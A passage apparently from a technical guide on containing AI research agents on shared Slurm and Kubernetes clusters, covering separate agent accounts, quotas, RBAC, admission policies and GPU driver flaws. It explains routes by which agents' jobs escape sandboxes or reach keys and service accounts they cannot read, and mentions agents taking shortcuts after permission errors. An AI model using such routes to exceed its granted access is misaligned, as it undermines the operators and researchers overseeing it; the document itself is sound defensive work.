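A Slurm job does not inherit the agent's sandbox, because `slurmd` starts the job on the compute node. The agent only runs `sbatch`, which sends the controller a request containing the script, the resources and the UID but no description of the sandbox. The job can therefore read the researcher's real SSH keys and write wherever the researcher can. CSCS warns that an agent that submits a job has full access to the user's account on the compute node.

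MIT's Office of Research Computing and Data publishes the same warning in a guide for its Engaging cluster, Simeon's *Running a Personal OpenClaw AI Assistant on Engaging*. The agent in the guide runs in a container that hides the home directory and by default has no Slurm commands. A researcher can add them with one setting, but the agent's jobs then run outside the container with all of her permissions. Simeon advises using the setting only after reviewing the agent's task.

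Restrictions in the agent's own program have the same weakness. On Gilbreth, Purdue supplies settings for Claude Code that forbid it to run `rm -rf`, which deletes whole directories, or to read the user's SSH keys. These rules apply to what the agent does through its own tools, but they don't control what a batch script does once the agent has submitted it. *ASCEND* (2026), which presents a system for running agents on several clusters, therefore treats checking a submission and isolating the job as separate problems.

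Running the job itself in a container can help if the container includes only the directories the job needs. Many clusters leave this choice to the user. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian cluster where a job submitted from the command line runs directly on the node unless the user specifies a container image. The operators accept this on a research cluster whose users they partly trust. At Purdue, containers automatically include home, project and scratch storage with write access, and the centre tells agents not to assume that a container protects those files.

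A site can also keep the agent from submitting jobs at all. CSCS suggests running it on a compute node in a container that doesn't include Slurm. This suits only agents that can do their work inside one allocation. Removing the Slurm commands may not be enough, because a program that can reach the local MUNGE service can still obtain a credential for the user's UID. The sandbox must hide that service too. According to *Admin Hardening Options*, a guide to an agent sandbox for Slurm clusters, bubblewrap can hide it but Landlock, another Linux mechanism, cannot. CSCS also points to two early-stage tools that intercept each submission and put the job in its own sandbox.

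### An account for the agent

A Slurm job keeps its UID on the compute node, so restrictions on that UID apply there too. *Admin Hardening Options* describes a setup in which the researcher `alice` (UID 1001) has a second account, `alice_ai` (UID 2001), that runs her agent and all its jobs. The kernel then prevents them from opening her private files or stopping her programs, and Slurm prevents them from cancelling her jobs. The guide is, by its own description, a personal analysis that no security professional has formally reviewed, but its central claim rests on ordinary Unix permissions.

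The second account also lets the controls that separate users apply between Alice and her agent. Lincoln Laboratory's firewall would treat `alice` and `alice_ai` as different users, and the settings that hide processes and jobs would keep the agent from seeing hers. The rule against users sharing nodes would stop the agent's jobs from running on the same node as hers. This protects her jobs, but it can also tie up two nodes for work that would fit on one.

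If the Harvard agents had used their own accounts, the operator could have seen directly in Slurm's accounting records which jobs they submitted. Linux's audit log could also record which files each agent account accessed and which commands it ran. An operator could suspend a runaway agent without locking out its researcher. Zheng and colleagues think that neither banning agents nor treating them as ordinary users is sustainable.

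*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) presents a platform for scientific workflows that takes the opposite approach, running every agent under the user's UID. The scheduler records the agent's jobs as the user's own. The platform has no shared credential for agents, and no agent has a privilege that its user lacks. This avoids the double authority behind the loss of Tymshare's billing records. It also keeps computing time charged to the person who owns the allocation. But the agent still has all of the user's privileges, so a planted instruction could affect all of the user's projects. A separate account limits that damage if the site gives it only the access the agent needs.

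### Two GPUs, ten running jobs, twenty submitted

The example in *Admin Hardening Options* also gives agents a Slurm account, `ai_agents`, and a quality of service with these limits for each user:

| Limit | Value | Highest possible use in a week |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in use at once | 2 | 336 GPU-hours |
| Processors in use at once | 64 | 10,752 processor-hours |
| Jobs running at once | 10 | No limit on the total |
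| Jobs running or waiting | 20 | No limit on the total |

Two GPUs in constant use for a week come to 2 × 168 = 336 GPU-hours. The GPU limit covers all the account's running jobs combined. The agent could run two one-GPU jobs and eight CPU-only jobs at the same time, but not ten GPU jobs.

This ceiling would suit a fairly busy research agent, since Safdar and Saadeldin's agent averaged about 240 GPU-hours a week. It prevents the account from taking over the cluster, but the fine-tuning job takes only 24 GPU-hours, so the account could run fourteen such jobs in a week, far more than one task requires.

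The job limits hardly restrict how often the agent can submit, because another job can take the place of each one that ends. At the Harvard agents' median job length of 193 seconds, ten slots could in principle handle about 31,000 jobs in a week. The cap of twenty prevents a loop from filling the queue with thousands of waiting jobs, but a loop of short jobs can still burden the scheduler.

Slurm can limit the total GPU-minutes that an association uses. Suppose the agent has a budget of 6,000 GPU-minutes, or 100 GPU-hours. Each fine-tuning job can use up to 1,440 GPU-minutes, so four full-length jobs would leave 240. If the site has enabled the `safe` enforcement option, Slurm will not start a fifth job, because the remaining budget would not let it finish. Without that option, Slurm would start the job and kill it when the budget ran out.

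The published commands need some additions. They make the new quality of service the account's default, but a job can request any other that the account has access to, so the administrator must also remove the others. Slurm must also be set to enforce the limits. Limits for each user do not restrict agents as a group. On a cluster with 1,600 users, if a fifth of them had such accounts, 320 agents could occupy 640 GPUs, nearly a third of a cluster the size of Harvard's. A limit on the whole `ai_agents` account would prevent that.

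An existing quality of service may be enough for some agents. Purdue's `standby` service runs jobs at low priority on idle machines for up to four hours without charging the user's account. If an agent had access only to `standby`, the twelve-hour fine-tuning job would have to run in at least three parts, with each later part resuming from a checkpoint. The agent would mostly use capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

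### What separate accounts cost

*Admin Hardening Options* rates the effort as high. The site must create accounts and groups, register them with Slurm and adjust permissions on shared data. Slurm also needs consistent UIDs across the cluster, so a new account normally has to exist on every node before its first job. One long-lived account per researcher is therefore more practical than a new account for each run. But if the researcher has three agents, they all run as `alice_ai` and can read or delete one another's files unless the site creates an account for each.

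Groups determine how the researcher and her agent exchange work. In the example, `alice` belongs to the agent's group and can read what it produces, but the agent does not belong to her private group. The agent belongs to `mylab_ai`, a group that lets all the laboratory's agents collaborate. One agent's mistake or planted text can reach the others through this group, much as the models at OpenAI passed notes through a software repository. A laboratory whose agents do not need to collaborate can omit it.

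A single `ai_agents` Slurm account makes it easy to see how much agents use, but it makes billing less direct because it combines the costs of many projects. Slurm can report usage by user, so the site can charge each agent's share to the right project. Alternatively, each project could have its own Slurm account for agents, which keeps the cost with the project but requires more records. Per-user limits also need adjusting. If every user may use 15% of a cluster, a researcher and her agent may together use 30% unless a shared limit covers both.

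The researcher also loses some convenience. Slurm normally lets an ordinary user cancel only her own jobs, so `alice` cannot stop `alice_ai`'s jobs from her usual login. The site can let her switch to the agent's account, which she needs to do anyway to start the agent. It must not let the agent switch to her account, because the agent could then regain all the authority that the separate account removed.

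### What the agent's account can still reach

An agent with its own account can still use the network. *Admin Hardening Options* proposes firewall rules for the agent's UID that block SSH connections and internal addresses but allow ordinary web traffic, which the agent needs to install packages and read documentation. Without a separate account, the same rules would also restrict the researcher. The rules cannot inspect encrypted web traffic, so the agent could send any file it can read to an outside server.

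An agent with a separate account can still read any files that other users have left open to everyone, along with the shared data that the laboratory has opened to agents. It can also query the scheduler and list directories as often as any other user. A sandbox is therefore still useful within the separate account. If the account can write to several projects, the sandbox can confine the agent to one during a session, but the agent's jobs need their own sandbox.

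The researcher can accidentally undo the separation by running a script that her agent has written. If she runs it as `alice`, it runs under UID 1001 and can open everything she can. Researchers will do this often, because much of what agents do is write code for them. She can keep the accounts separate by submitting the script as `alice_ai` and using her own account only to read the results.

She can also start the agent under her own account to save time, and the agent then has all her access again. A site could forbid this, but it would have to detect agents running under researchers' accounts to enforce the rule, and even the monitor at Harvard could miss some. Separate accounts therefore protect the researchers who use them more reliably than they protect a site from researchers who don't.

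## What a Kubernetes job can reach, and separate namespaces for agents

A job on a Kubernetes cluster runs with the permissions of the service account (an identity for programs) named in its specification, not those of whoever submitted it. The specification can also give the job access to keys and storage volumes. It can include almost anything in the job's own Kubernetes namespace, a named division of the cluster with its own permissions and quotas. An agent allowed to create jobs in a namespace can therefore use keys there that it has no permission to read. Running agents' jobs in a separate namespace keeps other people's keys out of their reach.

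### Subjects, roles and bindings

Kubernetes stores the state of a cluster, including its jobs, passwords, machines and permissions, as objects in a database. People and programs read or change these objects by sending requests to the API server, which accepts or rejects each request under role-based access control (RBAC) rules.

In RBAC, a subject is the user, group or service account that makes a request. A role is a list of rules, each of which pairs types of object with verbs such as `get`, `list`, `create` and `delete`. A binding gives a role to a subject. Ordinary roles and bindings apply in a single Kubernetes namespace, while a cluster role with a cluster role binding applies across the whole cluster. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, written for the company's managed Kubernetes service, advises administrators to grant permissions in as few namespaces as possible. Administrators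 can also bind a cluster role within a single namespace. Even the `cluster-admin` role, which allows any action on any object, then has no effect outside that namespace, according to *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026), which models these rules formally.

Rules can only add permissions, so a subject's permissions are the sum of all the roles bound to it. If an agent has a broad role that includes access to passwords, an administrator cannot remove that access with another rule and has to replace the role. Wildcards are risky because they also cover types of object added to the cluster later, and no other rule can exclude them.

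An RBAC rule can apply to a single named object, such as one configuration file that a program may update. Google Cloud notes that rules for `create` or `list` can't be limited this way. An administrator can use RBAC to decide whether an agent may create jobs, but not to restrict what those jobs contain.

Kubernetes normally stops users and service accounts from granting rights they lack. A research agent needs none of the exceptions listed in Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*. The verbs `escalate` and `bind` lift the restriction, `impersonate` lets an account act as another user, and the right to create service-account tokens gives its holder those accounts' access.

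A subject with `get` permission on the `nodes/proxy` resource can run commands in every pod on a node, and these commands bypass both the audit log and admission control. The permission looks harmless and monitoring tools have often needed it, so an administrator might give it to an agent that only has to read GPU usage. Version 1.36 made narrower permissions for common monitoring tasks a stable feature, according to the release announcement (Kubernetes, 2026).

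### From request to running pod

Suppose the researcher's laboratory has a Kubernetes namespace called `mylab`, and her agent launches the fine-tuning job there. The agent writes a specification that names a container image (a package with the training program and its libraries), two GPUs, a dataset and an output directory. The command-line client `kubectl` sends it to the API server with a credential from a configuration file, usually in the researcher's home directory. The job then passes through these steps:

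1. The API server identifies the subject from the credential.
2. RBAC checks whether this subject may create jobs in `mylab`. It does not look at the rest of the specification.
3. Admission control examines the contents. Built-in checks and the site's own policies can change the job or reject it. If it passes, the API server stores it.
4. The job controller, a part of Kubernetes, notices the new job and asks the API server to create a pod. A pod is a group of one or more containers that share a network address and storage. Admission control checks the pod too.
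5. The scheduler picks a node with two free GPUs. A batch queue can hold the job in a suspended state until there is room.
6. The kubelet, the Kubernetes service on each node, fetches the image, attaches the volumes and keys that the pod names, and starts the program.

Kubernetes checks the agent's permissions only when the agent creates the job. The controller then creates the pod under its own identity, and the kubelet supplies the keys without checking whether the agent could have read them. On a Slurm cluster, the job keeps the submitter's UID, and the kernel checks it each time the job opens a file. The UID inside a Kubernetes container comes from the image or the pod specification, so it doesn't reliably identify who submitted the job.

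If the specification names no service account, Kubernetes assigns the one called `default`. As Google Cloud explains, Kubernetes also places a token for the account in the pod unless somebody has switched this off, and the program can use the token to send requests to the API server. These tokens are normally short-lived, but a program can do a lot of damage in an hour if the account has broad permissions.

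### How "create jobs" reaches a storage key

Kubernetes stores passwords, tokens and keys in objects called Secrets. According to the Kubernetes documentation, permission to create workloads in a namespace implicitly grants access to the Secrets, configuration data and storage volumes that pods there can mount. It also grants the permissions of every service account in the namespace, because a pod can run as any of them.

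Suppose `mylab` contains a storage key that can change or delete all of the laboratory's datasets, which a colleague left there for a nightly backup job. It also contains a service account, `pipeline`, that can delete anyone's jobs. The agent's role only allows it to create jobs.

| What the agent asks for | Result |
|---|---|
| To read the storage key | Refused |
| To delete a colleague's job | Refused |
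| To create a job that names the storage key | Accepted, and the program in the job has the key |
| To create a job that runs as `pipeline` | Accepted, and the program can delete colleagues' jobs |

The role looks minimal, and an administrator who lists the agent's permissions will find nothing about Secrets. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent lacks the permission to read the key but has the authority to use it.

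This can happen without an attacker. If the agent's first job fails because it cannot open the dataset, the agent may look for a job that works, find the colleague's backup specification in the laboratory's code repository, and copy the line that names the key. The Harvard agents took similar shortcuts after permission errors. Then a mistake in the training script's cleanup code could delete any of the laboratory's datasets.

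RBAC alone cannot stop an agent that creates jobs from using a key in the same Kubernetes namespace. The agent needs permission to create jobs, and RBAC rules cannot forbid particular jobs or limit `create` to named objects. The site can move the key to another namespace or use an admission policy to check which keys a job names. The Kubernetes documentation recommends separating resources that need different levels of trust, and advises that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak".

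Attackers have already used this kind of access. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (Van Klinken, 2026) describes a 2025 theft of millions from a cryptocurrency exchange, which the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated. The thieves took over a developer's active session and used it to create a pod in the exchange's cluster. Through the pod they obtained the token of a software-deployment system's service account, which let them read Secrets and alter programs in several namespaces. The developer's right to create a pod gave the thieves this much access because the pod could reach a service account with far more permissions than a single program needed.

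### A Kubernetes namespace for agents' jobs

A pod can refer only to Secrets in its own Kubernetes namespace, as Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking the Bulkhead*. It can also use only service accounts in that namespace. If the agent may create jobs only in a new namespace, `mylab-agent`, its jobs cannot refer to the backup key or run as the `pipeline` service account.

This works only if the agent has its own credential. With the researcher's `kubectl` configuration, it could still create jobs in `mylab`, because the API server would treat its requests as hers. A separate Linux account also helps, because it keeps the agent from opening the configuration file in her home directory.

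The agent's identity should not be a service account in `mylab-agent`, because a job there could run as that account and submit more jobs. The administrator can keep the identity in a different Kubernetes namespace and bind it to a role in `mylab-agent`. The jobs then run as another service account, `runner`, which has no permissions and whose token Kubernetes does not mount. Training needs the dataset and the GPUs but not the API server.

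The number of namespaces a site needs depends on what its jobs may share. A job can use any Secret in its namespace, so `mylab-agent` should contain only Secrets that every job there may use. If all of a university's agents shared one namespace, a chemist's agent could use a linguist's data key. A separate namespace for each project prevents this and is usually enough.

Creating a new namespace for each run gives the narrowest access, but it also creates some problems. Something other than the agent should hold the right to create and delete the namespaces. Bindings refer to accounts by name, so the Kubernetes documentation warns that a new user with the name of a deleted one inherits any rights that nobody removed. OSV's *CLEANSTART-2026-AY21238* (2026), a vulnerability record, also describes a flaw that could let a pod bypass network policies while its namespace was being deleted. A site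 that deletes a namespace after every run should therefore stop the pods first.

Projects in separate namespaces also can't share a key. If two projects use the same dataset, each needs its own copy, and somebody has to update both when the key changes. Chen and colleagues found that developers often ask for a way around the restriction to avoid this work.

### Quotas, security levels and policies

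A Kubernetes namespace separates names and permissions, but on its own it does not limit how many GPUs its jobs use, what they do on the node or where they connect. WWT's *Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy* explains that Kubernetes has no built-in tenant object, so administrators have to combine several controls to isolate tenants.

| Part | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Service account `runner` | Requests from the job to the API server | Files, network and GPUs |
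| Resource quota | GPUs, processors, memory and number of objects | Total use over time |
| Pod Security level | Access to the node | Which Secrets and accounts a job may name |
| Admission policy | Anything written in the specification | What the program does once it runs |
| Network policy | Connections to and from the pod | Data that leaves through logs or storage |
| Dedicated nodes | Whose pods share a machine | Pods of other agents on the same nodes |

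A resource quota caps the total resources that pods in `mylab-agent` can request. With a quota of two GPUs, the API server refuses a pod that would bring the total to three. *Evaluating Kubernetes Performance for GenAI Inference* (2026) calls quotas and priority classes essential for sharing AI clusters fairly. Giving agents a low priority class lets people's jobs go first.

An ordinary Kubernetes quota can't cap total GPU-minutes as Slurm can, but it can limit how many job objects exist. Finished jobs count toward that limit until they are deleted, so an agent allowed twenty jobs could reach the limit in about an hour by running three-minute jobs one after another. Kubernetes can delete finished jobs automatically after a set time. A long delay would slow down an agent stuck in a loop of short jobs, but it would also hold up an agent that was testing scripts normally.

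The Pod Security Standards define three levels. Privileged has no restrictions. Baseline blocks the best-known ways for a pod to gain control of its node, such as mounting the node's file system. Restricted also requires the program to run without root and to give up most special kernel rights. A training job rarely needs more than Restricted allows. But all three levels let a pod mount any Secret in its namespace, so a strict level in `mylab` would not have protected the backup key. Labels on the Kubernetes namespace usually set the level, and an agent with permission to change these labels can lower it.

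Admission policies fill that gap because they can check any line of a specification. Administrators write them as short expressions that the API server evaluates. For `mylab-agent`, the policy could accept a pod only if it

- runs as `runner`
- names no Secret except the project's data key
- uses UID 2001, the UID of the agent's Linux account
- uses an image from the laboratory's own collection
- stops after 43,200 seconds, or twelve hours
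- runs on the nodes set aside for agents.

The rule on UIDs matters wherever pods mount a shared file system that controls access by UID, because without the rule an agent could specify the researcher's UID for its pod. The policy should apply to pods as well as jobs, since other types of object can create pods.

A network policy controls which connections a pod may make or accept. Without one, pods can generally connect to each other across the whole cluster. For `mylab-agent`, the policy can allow connections only to the storage service and the cluster's name service. The training program then cannot download packages, so the image must already contain them. Some network plugins ignore these policies, so the cluster needs one that enforces them.

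Kubernetes' *Reconciling the Past* (2026) describes one way around this separation that the project has decided not to fix. A user who can edit the list of addresses behind a service can direct traffic to pods in another namespace. Some network tools depend on this ability, so Kubernetes advises administrators to restrict who can edit the lists. An agent that only launches jobs doesn't need that permission.

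Dedicated nodes keep agents' pods off the machines that run other users' pods. An administrator marks a node with a taint, which repels every pod without a matching toleration. Anyone submitting a pod can add that toleration, so the admission policy has to keep other users' pods off the agents' nodes and prevent agents' pods from running elsewhere. Dedicated nodes also limit agents as a group. If the nodes have 64 GPUs, agents can never use more than 64 at once, however many agents have quotas. When agents have little work, those GPUs may sit idle while researchers wait for others.

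### The storage key again

With these parts in place, the same fine-tuning job has much less within reach.

| | In `mylab` | In `mylab-agent` |
|---|---|---|
| Keys a job can use | All, including the backup key for every dataset | One, which reads one dataset and writes to one output directory |
| Service accounts | Any, including `pipeline` | `runner`, with no permissions |
| GPUs at once | As many as are free | Two |
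| Running time | No limit | Twelve hours |
| Network | Any address | Storage and name service |
| Neighbours on the node | Any user's pods | Other agents' pods |

If the agent copies the line that names the backup key, the admission policy rejects the pod. Even without the policy, the pod could not start, because `mylab-agent` has no Secret with that name. The agent would see an error and probably try something else. It could still overwrite its own earlier checkpoints, because the job has to write to the directory that holds them.

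The agent could also leak the dataset. It needs to read its jobs' logs to check whether training worked, and anything a job prints can reach the model's provider through the agent's connection. The network policy applies only to pods in `mylab-agent`, and the agent may run elsewhere. If the dataset is confidential, the site has to restrict the agent's connection too, or limit what the agent can read from the logs.

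### Defaults in version 1.37

By default, a new Kubernetes namespace has no quota, no network policy and, on most clusters, no enforced Pod Security level, and the token for its `default` service account goes into every pod.

The announcement of version 1.37, released on 26 August 2026, lists no new restriction on which Secrets or service accounts a job may name (Kubernetes, 2026). The release turned on a feature that can help pods keep the memory they requested when a node runs short, but operators still have to opt into that protection in the kubelet's settings. It also changed storage on nodes that use SELinux, a Linux security system that labels files and programs. With some storage drivers, two pods with different labels can no longer share a volume on the same node, so an agent's pod may fail to start beside the researcher's.

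A node starts static pods from a local file without going through the API server. A bug had allowed these pods to refer to Secrets. Kubernetes 1.37 also prohibits this and removes the setting that let administrators keep the old behaviour.

A more useful addition, optional and still in beta, lets administrators load admission policies from files on the API server's disk. Any subject with enough rights can edit a policy stored as an ordinary object, which may include an agent that helps run the cluster. Policies on disk apply as soon as the server starts, and nobody can change them through the API.

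Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 22, 2026* (2026) reports an early, optional feature that runs a pod with no outside network connection. This could suit a training job if the node has already mounted the job's dataset and output directory. The issue lists 1.37.3 as the latest patch release, and version 1.38 is scheduled for 16 December 2026.

### What stays shared

Containers on a node use the same Linux kernel, whatever Kubernetes namespace they belong to. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy.Fail, a kernel flaw that affected Linux distributions going back to 2017. OVHcloud's *Copy.Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) warned customers that an ordinary user could become root and that a program in a container could take over the node, along with other tenants' work on it. The company offered a way to disable the faulty kernel module until it could supply a patched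 version. Quotas and RBAC do not protect against such a flaw. Running agents on dedicated nodes limits the damage, because all the pods on the machine belong to agents.

Kubernetes 1.36 made support for user namespaces stable. These are Linux namespaces, not Kubernetes ones, and they map root inside a container to an unprivileged user on the node, so a process that escapes the container has few rights outside it. Pods have to request this protection, and since the kernel provides it, a serious enough kernel flaw could defeat it. Pods that use GPUs on the same node also share the GPU driver.

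Some objects, such as nodes, cluster roles and definitions of new object types, belong to the whole cluster. Add-on programs called operators often have permissions across the cluster because they manage databases, storage or GPUs for all users. An operator can become a confused deputy if it accepts a request from one Kubernetes namespace and acts on it in another. Chen and colleagues used automated code analysis to examine 2,268 operators and judged more than 14% of them, over 300, potentially vulnerable. Developers had confirmed only eight cases when the paper was submitted, so the true share may be much lower. The affected vendors include NVIDIA, whose software runs on most GPU clusters.

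Kubernetes' own components can have the same weakness. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reports a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, objects that manage long-running programs such as databases. A user with write access to two types of object in one Kubernetes namespace could make the controller create a pod in a different one. Versions 1.34.12, 1.35.9, 1.36.5 and 1.37.1 fix it. An agent whose role covered only jobs could not have used this flaw. That is a good reason to keep an agent's role small even when extra permissions seem harmless.

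Finally, pods in `mylab` and `mylab-agent` might mount the same volume. If the agent's pod can write to a directory there from which the researcher's jobs load code, the agent can affect those jobs without any permission in `mylab`.

### Virtual control planes and separate clusters

A site that wants stronger separation can give agents their own control plane, the part of Kubernetes that contains the API server and controllers. In a virtual control plane, each tenant has a separate API server, and a controller copies the tenant's pods to the real cluster (Ye, 2022). The tenant normally cannot contact the real cluster's API server. It can define its own object types and act as administrator inside its boundary, according to Stakater's *Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy*. But the pods still run on the real cluster's nodes, so the security concerns of shared nodes remain (Kubernetes, 2021).

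| | Own Kubernetes namespace | Virtual control plane | Separate cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server | Shared | Own, in front of the shared one | Own |
| Cluster-wide objects | Shared | Mostly own | Own |
| Kernel and GPU driver | Shared, unless nodes are dedicated | Shared, unless nodes are dedicated | Own |
| Extra work | Roles, quotas and policies | Another control plane to run and upgrade | Another cluster to run, with its own GPUs |

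For most research agents, a virtual control plane adds overhead without addressing the main risks. An agent that launches training jobs doesn't need to define new object types. Its jobs can do the most harm through keys, storage and the kernel, and a virtual control plane protects the kernel no better than a Kubernetes namespace does. It makes more sense for agents that develop or test Kubernetes software, because that work often requires administrator rights.

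A separate cluster protects against kernel flaws and faulty operators, but WWT notes that each new cluster needs its own upgrades, policies, monitoring and backups. It also splits the GPUs into two pools, which makes them harder to share. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* uses the term "hard" multi-tenancy for strong isolation, often between tenants who do not trust one another. An agent that runs code from strangers, or works near medical records, may justify a separate cluster. Even then, a shared storage key or volume would link the two clusters again.

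### Slurm on Kubernetes

Some clusters run Slurm on top of Kubernetes, so a job's access depends on the permissions of both. CoreWeave's SUNK, for example, runs Slurm's services as Kubernetes workloads. When an agent submits the fine-tuning job with `sbatch`, Slurm starts it under the account's UID inside a pod the operator has set up. The pod determines which volumes the job can reach, and the UID determines which files it can open on them. The operator should make sure the pod has no service-account token the job could read, or every Slurm user might gain the service account's access.

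SUNK also lets programs create sandboxes, which are pods for running code, alongside Slurm jobs. Its scheduler submits a placeholder job to Slurm for each sandbox, so Slurm reserves the processors and memory while Kubernetes runs the pod. CoreWeave says this currently works only for sandboxes without GPUs. An agent might use a sandbox to test code while its training job runs under Slurm.

Placeholder jobs run as root by default, so Slurm probably doesn't count them towards the researcher's or the agent's limits. A client can specify a different UID in an annotation on the sandbox, and must do so to run the sandbox on a node that Slurm has reserved for one user. CoreWeave's guide describes no check that the UID belongs to the client, so an agent might be able to have its sandboxes recorded under a colleague's name. The operator can prevent this by fixing the UID in the policy of the runner,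 the component that creates the sandboxes. All sandboxes on that runner then have the same UID, so each agent account needs its own runner. However, the guide advises leaving the UID open when clients have to match the user of a training job.

The two systems also measure use differently. Slurm counts the processors and memory that a sandbox requests, but the sandbox may use more when the node has room. In CoreWeave's example, a sandbox that Slurm counts as half a processor can use up to two. At that ratio, an agent that has reached a Slurm limit of 64 processors could be using up to 256. Operators can enforce the limit by requiring each sandbox's request to equal its maximum.

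An agent with its own permission to create Kubernetes pods could bypass Slurm by naming the ordinary Kubernetes scheduler in the pod's specification. Its use would then appear in Kubernetes' records but not in Slurm's, and suspending its Slurm account would not stop it. An admission policy can require SUNK's scheduler for every pod in the agent's Kubernetes namespace. CoreWeave warns that changes to a runner's policy can take time to reach new sandboxes, even when the policy already shows the new value. An operator who has just tightened a runner's policy should therefore create a test sandbox and inspect its pod before relying on the change.

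## The shared GPU driver and Multi-Instance GPU

All programs on a node use its GPUs through one NVIDIA driver, whatever account or Kubernetes namespace they run in. The driver runs inside the Linux kernel, so a flaw in it can give a job control of the whole machine. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU into instances with their own compute units and memory. An agent's job and another user's job can then run on the same GPU, each with a fixed share of the hardware, but both still depend on the same driver.

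### From a training program to the GPU

Linux represents a GPU as a device file, such as `/dev/nvidia0`. When the fine-tuning job starts, its training program loads CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running general computations on GPUs. CUDA opens the device file and sends requests through it to the driver. The driver reserves GPU memory and maintains the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical memory locations. Two programs on the same GPU cannot read each other's weights as long as the driver sets up these tables correctly.

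By default, NVIDIA's driver lets every user open the GPU device files, so a program's UID, which decides its access to ordinary files, has little effect on which GPUs it can use. The program can use any GPU whose device file is visible to it. A site can restrict this with control groups, as Slurm does, or by putting only some of the device files in a job's container.

A container starts out with no GPU device files or driver libraries. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs as root to add both while the container is starting. To give a container one GPU out of four, the toolkit adds only that GPU's device file. It can also expose a single MIG instance. In NVIDIA's instructions for Docker, a widely used container program, the command that starts the container includes the instance's identifier, so whoever runs the command picks the instance. An agent that could start its own containers might pick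 an instance that belongs to someone else, so Slurm or Kubernetes should start them instead.

### One flaw, every container

Containers on a node share the GPU driver as well as the kernel, so a program that takes over the driver is no longer confined to its container. It can read the memory of other users' jobs and act as any user on the node.

The damage can also spread beyond the node. On a Slurm cluster, the program could read the node's copy of the authentication key and submit work under any UID. On Kubernetes, it would gain the kubelet's credential and the Secrets of the pods on that node. Running agents on dedicated nodes keeps other people's jobs off the affected machine, but under Slurm those nodes still need the key.

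An agent is unlikely to trigger such a flaw by mistake, because training programs use the driver in ordinary ways. A more likely cause is outside code, such as many Harvard agents copied or installed. Once such code runs in a GPU job, it can send requests to the driver.

### Driver and toolkit flaws since July 2025

NVIDIA describes vulnerabilities in security bulletins. Each vulnerability has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10. These are the main ones that affect Linux clusters:

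| Disclosed | Software | Possible effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | A container takes over the node | 1.17.8 |
| October 2025 | Driver, several flaws | Higher privileges, crashes, altered files | 535.274.02, 570.195.03, 580.95.05 |
| May 2026 | Driver, CVE-2026-24187 and others | Code execution, higher privileges, leaked or altered data | 535.309.01, 580.159.03, 595.71.05 |
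| July 2026 | Container Toolkit, CVE-2026-24260 | Code execution, higher privileges, altered data | 1.19.1 |
| September 2026 | Driver, 98 flaws | Code execution, higher privileges, leaked or altered data | 615.71.09, among others |

The toolkit flaw of July 2025 was in code that prepares a container before the job's program starts, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* rates its severity at 9.0. Because the toolkit runs as root, an agent that downloads a container image from a stranger may put the node at risk before any training begins. Restricting agents to the laboratory's own images reduces this risk.

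INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives the second toolkit flaw a score of 8.5. Operators have to update, because Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards.

The worst driver flaw disclosed in May 2026 scored 8.8, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026). Another, described in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), could give an ordinary user improper access to GPU resources. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, warned its member sites that the Linux driver flaws looked like the most relevant part of that month's updates. The 30 September bulletin was much longer. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 98 driver flaws, 63 of high severity and 35 of medium.

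These records describe what an attacker could do, and none reports an attack. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported no known attacks using the October 2025 flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the July 2025 toolkit flaw or of CVE-2026-24190 when it assessed them.

Fixes can take months to reach a cluster. Amazon released its Linux package for one of the May flaws on 24 July, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-312* (2026). Sites on the 570 driver series had received a fix in October 2025, but support for the series had ended by May, so they had to move to a different one. Replacing the driver also means stopping every GPU job on the node. A twelve-hour limit on agents' jobs lets the operator empty the agents' nodes within half a day, while a researcher's training run might occupy a node for a week.

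Virtual machines reduce the dependence on one driver because each has its own kernel and copy of the driver. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, a chapter of its MIG guide, lists two arrangements. The operator can give a whole GPU to one virtual machine or use NVIDIA's vGPU software to share a GPU among several. In either case, a job that takes over its driver controls only its own virtual machine. But vGPU also needs a manager program on the host. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the most severe flaw in the September bulletin, scored 9.9, was in the Linux version of that manager. Giving a whole GPU to one virtual machine avoids the manager but prevents anyone else from using that GPU.

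### Four ways to allocate a GPU

An operator can give each job a whole GPU or let several jobs share one. Sharing suits agents because many of their jobs are tests that last a few minutes and need only a small part of a GPU.

With time-slicing, jobs take turns on the GPU. Each has all the compute units during its turn, but their data stay in the GPU's memory together. If one job fills the memory, the next may fail. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025) notes that time-slicing does not guarantee isolation and that a demanding job can slow down its neighbours.

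NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. Since the Volta generation of 2017, each program has had its own address space, but a serious fault in one can still end the others. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes MPS as unsuitable for users who don't trust each other because its programs share one address space, which is true only of GPUs older than Volta. By default, MPS also serves only one Linux user at a time. It therefore works well for an agent that runs many small tests under its own account, but less well for sharing a GPU between that agent and other people.

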